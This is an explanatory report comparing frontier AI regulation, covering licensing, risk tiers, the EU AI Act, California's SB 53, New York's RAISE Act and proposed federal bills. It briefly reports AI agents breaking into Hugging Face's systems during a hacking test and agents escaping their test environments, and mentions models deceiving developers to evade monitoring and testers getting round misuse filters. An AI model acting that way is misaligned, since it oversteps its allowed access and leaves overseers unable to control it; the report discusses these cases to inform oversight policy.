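# Regulating frontier AI: licensing, liability, audits and risk tiers compared with human oversight, participation and worker voice

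## What has to be governed, and the two kinds of approach

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A single general-purpose model can write software, summarise a contract and operate a web browser, whereas most earlier systems did one task. Laws usually identify frontier models by the amount of computing used to train them, often together with a revenue test for the company. Few companies can build one. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. The best-known American builders are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

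A government that wants to reduce the risks from these models can regulate the companies that build them, for instance by requiring permission before release or making them pay for damage. It can also give power to the people who supervise AI systems, work alongside them or live with their results. Under either approach, someone has to know about a problem in time to act on it. That person changes several times between the first training run and everyday use.

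### The life of a frontier model

The company that trains a model is its developer. Its staff and contracted data workers first collect text, images and code, clean the material and label part of it. During the next stage, pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts its weights, the numerical settings that determine its output, to reduce its errors. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a "base model" with broad knowledge but little preparation for any particular use. Outsiders see almost nothing of this process. A firm that rents out the chips may know that a very large job is running, but not what the resulting model will be able to do.

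Developers then adapt the base model for use, in a stage called post-training. They train it further on selected examples, and they use reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people prefer or that a program can verify as correct, such as the answer to a mathematics problem. Developers alternate between training and testing until they are satisfied with the results, so the two stages overlap. The tests cover what the model could help someone do, such as make a weapon or break into a network, and how well its safeguards work.

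The developer chooses and runs most of these tests, and government testers take part by agreement. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has arrangements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to examine models before public release, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS. Such access can reveal faults. Anthropic and OpenAI gave CAISI and its British counterpart non-public versions of their misuse filters. The government testers found several ways round the filters, and the companies used the findings to strengthen them (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*).

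Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, sometimes long before public release or without any release. Staff use the model to write code, run experiments and help build its successor. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that internal versions often have fewer safeguards than public ones, sometimes complying with any request, and may also have permissions that no customer would get, such as changing experimental code or launching training runs. Regulators can learn about a public product from user complaints, researchers' tests and press coverage. Internal use produces none of these, so regulators cannot find out for themselves which systems exist or what they do.

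Researchers disagree about what counts as internal deployment. Kwon and Casper count only systems that stay exclusively within the company. Charnock and colleagues define it by the task, so a model already on sale counts if the developer also uses it for work such as AI research or training the next model. The wider definition covers more of what matters for safety, since a public model can shape its successor as easily as a secret one. Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose facts that outsiders generally don't know, including how long models run without human steering (seconds, hours or days) and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews.

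Before release, the developer combines the model with other software, such as filters and a chat interface, to make a usable system. The developer may keep the weights private and sell access over the internet, or publish them for anyone to download, in which case it cannot recall them. An organisation that uses the system, such as an employer, a hospital or a public agency, is a deployer. A deployer sees how the system behaves in its own work but depends on the developer for information about training and test results. A job applicant or patient may see only the decision, and sometimes does not know that an AI system contributed to it.

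Developers keep changing their systems after release. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for its most capable publicly available model, on 3 September 2026. By 29 September the company had corrected some health test results, revised its account of the alignment tests, and added sections on two further models and on a line of always-on agents that run on Astra. An approval covering only the 3 September product would have been out of date by then.

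Astra is also an example of a developer making the safety decisions about its own model. In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. Astra was not involved. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company then paused certain training for two weeks, delayed a large training run until 28 August, concluded that Astra had reached OpenAI's "Critical" level of hacking capability, and planned a release that limited the most advanced functions to a small group of testers. OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran the evaluation and judged the safeguards sufficient. The government learned of the delay because the company chose to tell it, as a White House official confirmed in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

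### The instruments, and when they act

Eight instruments recur in laws and proposals. They take hold at different points in this sequence.

| Instrument | What it is | Where it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | A ban on training, using or releasing a model without an authority's permission | Before whichever step the law names |
| Risk-based regulation | Rules whose duties grow with the estimated risk of a system, a use or a developer | At every stage; the risk tier settles which other duties apply |
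| Safety framework | A developer's written plan for finding and reducing severe risks | From training and testing through to updates |
| Audit | A structured check by outsiders of a model or developer against a stated claim or standard | At any stage to which the auditor has access |
| Liability | A legal duty to compensate for harm: under negligence only if care fell short, under strict liability regardless of care | After harm, though the prospect of paying can change conduct earlier |
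| Human oversight | A named person's duty and power to watch an AI system and to correct or stop it | During use, at the developer or the deployer |
| Worker voice | Workers' means of influencing decisions, through unions, works councils (elected staff bodies), bargaining or protected reporting | Mostly when an employer brings in a system; also inside developers |
| Participation | A part for affected people or the public in decisions about AI | In principle at any stage |

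An audit can cover much more than the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses the word for third-party assessment of safety and security practices at leading AI companies, including how a company guards its model weights and whether it follows its own procedures.

Lawyers divide such rules by timing. A company must meet a before-the-fact rule, such as a licence, before an activity starts. An after-the-fact rule, such as liability, applies once harm has happened. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) reviews scholarship arguing that before-the-fact rules may prevent harms that litigation could only compensate. However, these rules require an authority to judge a danger before it has much evidence, so it may delay a harmless model or approve a dangerous one. A court can examine the facts of an actual injury, but only after the harm is done, and money is a poor remedy for a death. Some duties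 fit neither category. A human overseer acts while the system is running, and a duty to report incidents applies after one event but is meant to help prevent the next.

Whether a rule for frontier models applies before or after the fact also depends on the activity being regulated. Kwon and Casper trace much current regulation to product law, which treats development and use as separate periods and attaches duties when a product enters the market. A test that a developer must pass before release comes before customers use the model, but it may come months after the developer starts using it internally. Kwon and Casper contrast the product law approach with the regulation of nuclear plants, where inspectors work on site, and of medicines, where companies must submit trial plans to the regulator before testing begins.

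### Two families that laws mix

The first kind of approach, which includes licensing, liability, audits, risk tiers and safety frameworks, puts duties on the developer and relies on authorities, courts and auditors to enforce them. This works only if those bodies can identify the few companies that matter and obtain and understand the relevant facts. The second kind, which includes human oversight, worker voice and participation, gives power to people close to the system or affected by it. Its premise is that a nurse, a warehouse worker or a benefits claimant will notice things that no laboratory test covers. These people also need the information, time and authority to act on what they notice, which a law granting them the role does not automatically provide.

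Existing laws draw on both approaches. The EU's AI Act places testing and reporting duties on the developers of the largest models and separately requires human oversight of high-risk uses. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, makes developers publish a safety framework and also protects employees who report dangers. Developers' own safety plans can also rely partly on human oversight. OpenAI's safeguards for internal use of Astra, for example, include automatic monitoring that alerts staff who can stop a task.

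### From licensing to safety frameworks, and the pressure of 2026

In 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared, OpenAI called for powerful models to be licensed. The EU was rewriting its draft AI Act to cover them, and governments met in Britain for the first AI Safety Summit. California's legislature then passed SB 1047, the most demanding approach in the United States. The bill would have imposed duties on developers, operators of large computing clusters and auditors, and required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security".

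The laws that followed, California's SB 53 in September 2025 and New York's RAISE Act that December, were lighter and centred on a safety framework that the developer writes and publishes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025. CSIS concludes that the heaviest state proposals failed while those close to existing industry practice became law. Staying close to industry practice made agreement easier, but it also let companies decide much of what the rules contain, and companies can later change what they commit to. In February 2026, Axios notes, Anthropic rolled back its promise to pause training if a model's capabilities outran the company's ability to control them.

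Events in 2026 reopened the question. In April Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, a model that had reportedly found thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself, and the White House briefly considered government review before release. Its June order made such review voluntary. The Hugging Face break-in came in July. In September the heads of six large technology companies signed a voluntary accord with President Donald Trump that provides for internal and external auditors.

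Democrats then won both houses of Congress in the November midterm elections, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In an exit poll cited in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. Because the poll combined the two subjects, its results can't separate worry about frontier models from anger over electricity bills. In response to a September survey question about AI alone, 64% of Americans said it had developed too fast, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

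A federal law is still uncertain, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and Trump keeps his veto until January 2029. Democrats also disagree among themselves over licensing, liability and a bank-style federal charter for AI firms, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*. But the range of proposals under consideration has widened. CSIS, whose analysis runs to June 2026, found that SB 1047's shutdown requirement had lost support. By November, Crowell & Moring listed a federal "kill switch" bill among the proposals for the new Congress, along with bills on audits, emergency stop orders, liability for hacking by AI agents and an outright ban on superintelligence (AI that exceeds human abilities).

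### Who favours what

Developers have mostly accepted published safety frameworks and resisted rules that specify the details. Industry opposed compulsory outside evaluation in Europe, and a similar requirement was dropped from New York's law after fierce opposition. Since the summer of 2026, several chief executives have asked governments to take a larger role, though AP found it unclear how much supervision the executives would accept.

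Many safety researchers want checks that developers do not control. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who helped to draft the EU's code of practice for large models, says companies should not "grade their own homework". The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute supports compulsory audits for every frontier developer. Some campaigners go further. Irreplaceable, a new group, wants a halt to all frontier development.

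Unions approach AI as a workplace issue. The AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, asks in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) for worker input during research and development, during deployment and at the bargaining table. At a union summit in spring 2026, labour leaders called on Congress and the states to act, and their complaints included surveillance and dismissal by software (Weykamp, *Punching In*, 2026). Civil-rights organisations have likewise tended to focus on deployers, seeking tests for discrimination and a right to notice and appeal when an automated system makes a decision about a person.

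Sceptics of new regulation doubt that early restrictions make anyone safer. Frazier (2025) argues in *Following Trump Executive Order on AI, Congress Must Act* that developers learn how to reduce risks by experimenting, and that state laws on training and deployment hinder this. He wants Congress to permit new models, protect supervised trials and encourage companies to share what they find. The Trump administration has opposed binding rules mainly on grounds of innovation and competition with China. Views on regulation only roughly follow party lines, since Republicans have introduced or co-sponsored bills on audits and developer liability.

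### Four questions for any instrument

These groups often talk past one another because they want different things from regulation. Four questions make the differences easier to see.

- Does the instrument prevent harm? It has to take effect before the dangerous step, and somebody must be able to stop that step.
- Does it reveal harm, or the risk of it, to people outside the company while they can still respond?
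- Does it compensate those who suffer harm, and can whoever owes the money pay?
- Does it give affected people a say, meaning some power to change a decision as well as a chance to comment on it?

OpenAI's pauses and added safeguards for Astra may well have prevented harm, although the main evidence comes from the company's own tests. Outsiders learned of the risk before release, but OpenAI chose when and how they were told. The measures included nothing for people whom a failure might injure, and the people whose networks such a model could attack had no say in when it was safe enough to release.

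## Deciding which developers and systems the rules cover

Each of these instruments needs a rule about whom it binds. A regulator with a small staff can't inspect every chatbot as closely as it inspects Astra, and most chatbots don't need it. Risk-based regulation is meant to solve this problem, and whoever designs such a scheme has to do five things:

1. Name the harms that the rules should prevent.
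2. Choose a proxy for risk, meaning a feature that officials can check and that tends to go with those harms.
3. Draw the tiers, by fixing the points at which duties begin or increase.
4. Attach duties to each tier, from a notice to users up to a ban.
5. Revise all of this as the technology changes, and settle in advance who may do so.

The choice of harms affects every later step. California and New York legislated against "catastrophic risk", which they define as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. A biased hiring tool that wrongly rejected a million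 applicants would fall outside this definition. The EU wanted to cover that kind of harm too, so it needed tiers for uses as well as for models.

### Four proxies for risk

A rule based on use places more duties on a system that ranks job applicants than on one that recommends films, whichever model each uses. This works well when the danger comes from the setting, because the employer knows whom the system affects, but badly when the danger comes from training, because an employer has little chance of finding a hidden fault in the model. Broad definitions can also cover trivial uses. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, gives the example of a Texas bill, HB 1709, under which an employer advertising a job on social media might have had to write an impact assessment because an algorithm decides who sees the post.

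Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) explains that governments adopted this measure because a company can estimate it before training, since it has to plan and pay for the compute. Governments would rather act on capabilities directly, but developers often discover what a model can do only after training or even release. Belfield puts GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at 2×10^25 FLOP.

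He assumes that more compute will keep producing more capable models, and he accepts that better algorithms would weaken his case. In September 2024, the month of his paper, OpenAI released o1, which got much of its ability from reinforcement learning and from extra computing while answering. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that its small version, o1-mini, could outperform many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet almost certainly fell below the usual American threshold of 10^26 FLOP. They also list questions that any compute rule must settle, such as whether to count computing used to generate synthetic training data, or a failed run that the developer has to restart. California's law counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but doesn't mention synthetic data or failed runs.

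Outsiders also struggle to check the figure. CSIS reports that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed only three models above 10^26 FLOP: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. Anthropic's Mythos was not on the list, despite its hacking ability. Outsiders can't tell whether a model is absent because its training run was smaller or because data is missing.

Measured capability is the most direct indicator of danger. A test might show, for instance, whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. But test results come late, and a law that applied only after a developer had found a dangerous ability would reward developers for not looking. California and New York therefore first use compute to determine which companies the law covers, and those companies then set capability thresholds in their own safety plans.

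Annual revenue is a poor measure of danger. Legislators use it mainly to spare small firms the cost of compliance. A laboratory with rich investors and a powerful model but nothing on sale would have almost no revenue. A threshold based on spending would be more likely to cover it.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base coverage on how much a company spends. Their sample clause covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on developing broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one, though the amount is only an illustration. A covered company would owe duties for its activities as a whole, much as a bank does.

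Their main argument is that some serious dangers aren't tied to any single model. A foreign government might steal an algorithm that the developer guarded badly. An employee might sabotage the company's safety systems. Hundreds of small models, each below the compute threshold, might together do what one large model can't. A rule that applies to the company can cover all three cases. It also avoids arguments over when an updated model counts as new, because the company can report regularly on whatever it is training, storing or selling. The list of leading companies changes more slowly than the list of leading models, so legislators would have to revise the criteria for coverage less often.

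One objection is that a company could split its research budget among subsidiaries to stay under the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and banking regulators already know how to look through such arrangements, and that evasion would be obvious in an industry with so few firms. The more serious objection is that dangerous capabilities may spread to cheaper models. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, reportedly cost about $6 million, although CSIS notes that its total computing cost seems to have been much higher. If models well behind the frontier could help someone make a biological weapon, a $1 billion threshold would miss most of the danger. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to this, though they think the leading firms would still need rules of their own.

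A spending test would also cause accounting disputes. The sample clause covers work aimed at reasoning "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition", and a large technology company could argue at length about which of its projects fit. The case for company-wide duties is therefore stronger than the case for spending as the only trigger. Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves call a mixed design, with a model-based trigger and company-wide duties, a sensible intermediate step. California and New York have adopted something close to it.

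### The EU's two sets of tiers

The EU AI Act has one set of tiers for uses and another for general-purpose models, and the same product can fall under both. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, changed the Act's timetable. The dates below come from Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) and, for the newest ban, from The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

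| Tier | Examples or duties | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited uses | Social scoring, manipulative techniques, emotion recognition at work | 2 February 2025 |
| Prohibited uses added in 2026 | Systems that generate intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses | Recruitment, credit scoring, education, law enforcement | 2 December 2027 |
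| High-risk products | Medical devices, toys, lifts | 2 August 2028 |
| Transparency | Telling users that they are dealing with AI, disclosing deepfakes | 2 August 2026 |
| All general-purpose models | Technical documentation, copyright policy, summary of training content | 2 August 2025 |
| General-purpose models with systemic risk | Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity | 2 August 2025 |

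The duties for high-risk uses, which include human oversight under Article 14, were due in August 2026. According to Legal 500, the EU postponed them because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up authorities. The delay has a lasting effect because a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin will be covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A recruitment tool that a private employer buys in November 2027, before the duties begin, could therefore stay outside the rules for years. Separate rules apply to systems that public authorities use.

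The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, though its developer may try to rebut this. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, can also designate a model below that threshold. The Act describes the resulting duties only broadly, and a voluntary Code of Practice gives the detail. Companies that sign the Code must write a safety framework that identifies, among other things, who inside the company handles risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) includes a checklist for assigning these jobs.

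The Commission has been able to enforce the model rules since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

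The European Commission later questioned OpenAI and Anthropic again about AI agents that had broken out of their test environments. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told reporters that the companies had filed the incident reports the AI Act requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. A duty to report incidents can't solve that problem, because developers can report only what they notice.

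Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις* cites unnamed sources who told Bloomberg that formal investigations may follow in December or January. The Commission confirms only the requests for information. Because the Act makes exceptions for research, any case might depend on whether a failure during internal testing counts as a failure to assess risk.

### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

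The two American laws share most of their definitions. An amendment of 27 March 2026 gave New York's RAISE Act the same compute and revenue thresholds as California's law (Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*). According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the 10^26 compute threshold comes from President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, which has since been rescinded.

| | EU, models with systemic risk | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
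|---|---|---|---|
| In force | August 2025; fines since August 2026 | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Compute | Above 10^25 FLOP, or by designation | Above 10^26 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
| Revenue | No test | Above $500 million for the fuller duties | Above $500 million for the fuller duties |
| Incident reports | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm (Code of Practice) | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
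| Highest penalty | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

Both states put developers into two groups. Anyone who trains a model using more than 10^26 FLOP is a "frontier developer" and must publish a short transparency report with each release, report critical safety incidents, and make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A "large frontier developer" is one that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, including affiliates. It must also write, publish and follow a safety framework, and review it every year. The framework must cover ten subjects, including capability thresholds, protection of model weights, the use of outside assessors and risks from internal use.

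California's SB 53, archived by AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), partly closes the gap around internal deployment. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. However, the public can't read these summaries, and developers don't have to publish a transparency report for a model they use only internally.

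The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. Loss of control over a model or theft of its weights counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring counts without an injury, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An agent that escaped and damaged only computers might therefore never be reported.

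New York requires large developers to register with a new office, DIGIT, through a portal the state opened in November 2026, and to pay a share of the office's costs. The final bill from the New York State Senate bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. This requirement resembles a licence, except that the statement covers ownership, addresses and contacts, and DIGIT doesn't judge whether the model is safe. Failing to file costs $1,000 a day. A new centre at Binghamton University will help DIGIT review companies' safety frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. The attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

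The three regimes also differ in how quickly they can change. The AI Office can designate a smaller model as covered on its own. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend updated definitions every year from January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. In New York, DIGIT can add reporting requirements by rule, but the RAISE Act fixes the thresholds.

### Where nine frameworks agree

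CSIS compared six state bills, the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, the commitments AI companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, and a proposal by Anthropic. All nine include a safety plan, at least partial publication of that plan, an assessment of dangerous capabilities, and measures to reduce the risk. All except Anthropic's proposal also include security measures such as protecting model weights, and most protect employees who report dangers.

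The frameworks differ much more in whom they bind and which harms they cover. SB 53 and RAISE bind only developers, while Illinois's SB 315 also places duties on outside auditors. Every American bill covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and serious crimes committed by a model acting largely alone, and most now also cover loss of control. The EU's code also covers large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, and the EU regulates more models than any state does.

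This agreement shows what industry and politicians will accept, but it is weak evidence that the common core prevents harm. CSIS attributes the agreement to the same people and companies taking part in each place. Bengio, for example, supported California's SB 1047 before he worked on the EU code. New York and Massachusetts moved towards SB 53 after its final text had shown what could pass. The common core may soon become federal policy as well. A bipartisan draft bill of June 2026, the Great American AI Act, uses the same elements and would suspend state laws on AI development for three years.

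### Why companies write their own plans

Neither state specifies how safe a model must be. According to an analysis of an earlier version of SB 53 for the California State Assembly, the bill set no particular standards for the plans and only required developers to explain their approach. Legal scholars call this management-based regulation, in which a company must study its own hazards, write a plan and carry it out. Cary Coglianese and David Lazer set out the theory in a 2003 article, contrasting it with rules that require a particular technology, such as a chimney filter, or a particular result, such as an emissions limit. They thought it suited industries where firms differ too much for one technique to fit all and where the government can't easily measure results.

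Frontier AI meets the second condition especially well. Nobody can measure how close a model is to causing a catastrophe, and developers know far more about their models than regulators do. A detailed technical rule written in early 2024 would probably have missed the reasoning models that appeared that autumn.

American food and chemical companies have worked under rules of this kind for decades. In Lori Bennear's 2007 study of manufacturing plants, those in states that required pollution-prevention planning reduced their toxic releases more than plants elsewhere, although the advantage faded after some years. This suggests that compulsory planning can change behaviour even when the company writes the plan. The study is an imperfect guide to AI because the plants also had to report their toxic releases, so outsiders could compare plans with results. A plan to prevent a rare disaster can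 look successful for years without having been tested.

According to CSIS, the organisation SaferAI rated risk management as weak or very weak at companies that had published safety frameworks, and the best scored 34%. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 index found that only three of seven firms reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks, such as biological or cyber terrorism.

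A weak framework can still be lawful. Both states can fine a large developer that breaks its own framework, which gives developers a reason to make vague promises that leave the attorney general little to enforce. A developer can also weaken its framework later if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A retreat like Anthropic's from its promise to pause training would be legal on those terms.

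New York has somewhat better tools here, since its law requires the framework to describe the company's practices "in detail". But neither statute lets officials stop a release because a plan is inadequate. An earlier version of RAISE would have barred developers from deploying models that posed too high a risk, but legislators removed that provision.

### Two firms under three laws

Suppose Firm A has trained a model using 2×10^26 FLOP and earned $600 million last year, while Firm B has trained one using 3×10^25 FLOP and earned $100 million. Both offer their models in the EU, California and New York, and neither has affiliates. A common way to estimate training compute is to multiply the number of parameters (the model's weights) by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data, and by six. Firm B could have used 3×10^25 FLOP to train a model with 500 billion parameters on 10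 trillion tokens, since 6 × (5×10^11) × 10^13 = 3×10^25.

The EU's rules for systemic risk apply to both firms regardless of revenue, because Firm A exceeds the threshold twentyfold and Firm B threefold. The maximum fine is 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Firm A, the maximum would be 3% of turnover, or roughly $18 million. For Firm B, 3% would be only $3 million, so the maximum would be €15 million, more than a tenth of its annual revenue.

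California's law applies only to Firm A, which counts as a large frontier developer and has the full set of duties. New York's law will do the same from 1 January 2027 and will also require Firm A to register. Firm B has no duties under either law. The largest fine for a first violation in either state is $1 million, about 0.17% of Firm A's revenue.

Small changes in the facts would alter these results. With revenue of $450 million, Firm A would still have to publish basic transparency reports and report incidents, but it would no longer need a safety framework. The main penalty clauses in both laws apply only to large frontier developers, so even these remaining duties would have little force. Firm B would take on the same duties if further training added more than 7×10^25 FLOP to its model. The trigger that Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest might cover either firm or neither, because it depends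 on spending, and an AI company with willing investors can spend far more than it earns.

Neither state's threshold depends on what the models can do. If Firm B's model turned out to be the better of the two at hacking, it would stay outside both laws until a legislature changed the definition.

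## Requiring permission before a model is trained or released

A licensing law would let officials block a model's release, a power they do not have under California's and New York's laws. No American law requires such a license for frontier AI, but the idea has had prominent supporters since 2023, and several bills in Congress borrow parts of it.

### What the permission could cover

Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, identifies three stages that a government could license: assembling the hardware, training the model and deploying it. In his example, Microsoft would need a licence for its data centre, and OpenAI would need one to train a frontier model there and another to offer it to customers. A legislature could instead require a single licence before development starts. It could also license only the release, but make approval depend on how the company had trained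 and guarded the model.

Licensing a firm is much like chartering a bank. The authority examines the company's security, management and staff, then supervises it continuously. This suits the company-wide dangers that Ball and Ramakrishnan describe, but the authority learns little about what the company's next model can do.

Licensing each training run would let the authority act before a dangerous model exists, but it would have to decide using only plans, compute estimates and results from smaller models. With a licence for release, the authority can test the finished model, but the licence does not cover the developer's earlier internal use. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition that includes Consumer Reports and Public Citizen therefore asked the Senate in September for more examination of models before both internal and external deployment.

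Licensing internal deployment would close that gap but hinder research. Developers produce new versions constantly, and requiring approval for each one would halt their work. A narrower rule could require permission only when a company first lets a model do something new, such as run unattended for days or change the code that trains its successor.

### The steps of a licence

Whatever the licence covers, the procedure has seven steps.

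1. The company meets a trigger, such as a compute threshold, a level of spending or a dangerous capability.
2. It applies, describing the model, its intended use and its safeguards, early enough for the authority to test something.
3. The authority gathers evidence. It can read the developer's test results, repeat the tests or run its own, for which it needs access to the model and sometimes to the weights.
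4. It approves, refuses or approves for limited use, applying a standard that the law sets.
5. It attaches conditions. Smith suggests protection against theft, tests at intervals during training, and safeguards that continue after release.
6. The developer watches for problems and reports them, while the authority inspects. A major update may need a fresh application.
7. The authority suspends the licence if the company breaks a condition or a new danger appears. It can make a developer switch off a model that runs on the developer's own computers, but it can't recall weights that people have downloaded.

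The burden of proof decides most close cases, because current tests can't show that a frontier model is safe. An American drug company must show that its product works and is safe enough to sell, so doubt counts against approval, whereas doubt favours release if a government must prove that a model is dangerous. A draft that US senators discussed in September 2026 falls between these approaches. Under the draft, the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

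Lawmakers also have to decide how much danger is too much. An absolute standard sets a limit, for instance a foreseeable risk of killing 50 people. The limit also needs a probability, since almost any powerful tool has some tiny chance of contributing to 50 deaths. A comparative standard is based on how much danger the model adds to what existing models make possible. This is easier to test, but the accepted level of danger can rise gradually with every approval. A procedural standard requires only that the developer ran certain tests and followed its plan. This is the easiest standard for officials to apply, but a developer could meet it and still release a dangerous model.

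American proposals for access to models before release allow 21 to 45 days, whereas the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) aims to decide on a standard new drug in about ten months. A few weeks may suit companies that release several models a year, but it leaves no time for slow experiments, such as testing whether novices can follow a model's instructions in a real laboratory.

Legislators must also decide what happens if the authority misses its deadline. Under the 1938 American drug law, a company could start selling a new drug after 60 days unless the FDA objected. In 1960 and 1961 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept the sedative thalidomide off the market by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. The drug caused severe birth defects in other countries. In 1962 Congress changed the law to require FDA approval before a new drug could be sold.

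Companies can usually appeal against a refusal. Much less attention goes to whether anyone else can appeal against an approval, although many countries let neighbours challenge a factory's permit. A similar right for hospitals or network operators would give some of those at risk a say, but it would also give competitors a way to delay each other's models.

### The proposals, from a ban to a voluntary review

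Markus Anderljung and more than 20 co-authors, some of them at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, made the best-known early case in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They argued that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse after release, and that models spread quickly. They proposed safety standards, registration and reporting so that officials could see what companies were building, and a way to enforce the standards. One enforcement option they discussed was requiring a licence to deploy a model or to develop one.

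Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed licensing in a framework the same year. Their 2025 bill is weaker. It would require developers to take part in a testing programme before deploying a model, but not to pass, so a model with alarming results could still go on sale. Publishing a model's weights would count as deployment. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* says the Energy Department would have 90 days after enactment to set up the programme, and companies that failed to comply would pay at least $1 million a day. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* adds that some of the tests would be classified. The contents page of a 2026 draft from Senator Blackburn's office lists a programme with the same name as the bill's testing programme.

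Senator Mark Warner's July 2026 bill would give the government access to frontier models before release but no power to block them. Under the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, as Warner's office published it, developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) a frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release. The NSA would then offer security advice that the company could ignore. The law firm King & Spalding, in *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access*, describes Warner's July package as the first federal mandate for access before release. Warner later introduced a second bill that would provide for 45 days of access. PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* names Brian Schatz and Andy Kim as its co-sponsors.

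The July bill also shows how an access rule can become more like a licence. A company that failed to hand over its model would have seven days to correct the violation, by both giving the NSA access and withdrawing the model. If it didn't, it would owe at least $100,000 for each day that the model was available without the NSA's advice. The bill sets no deadline for that advice, so a slow agency could prolong the fine.

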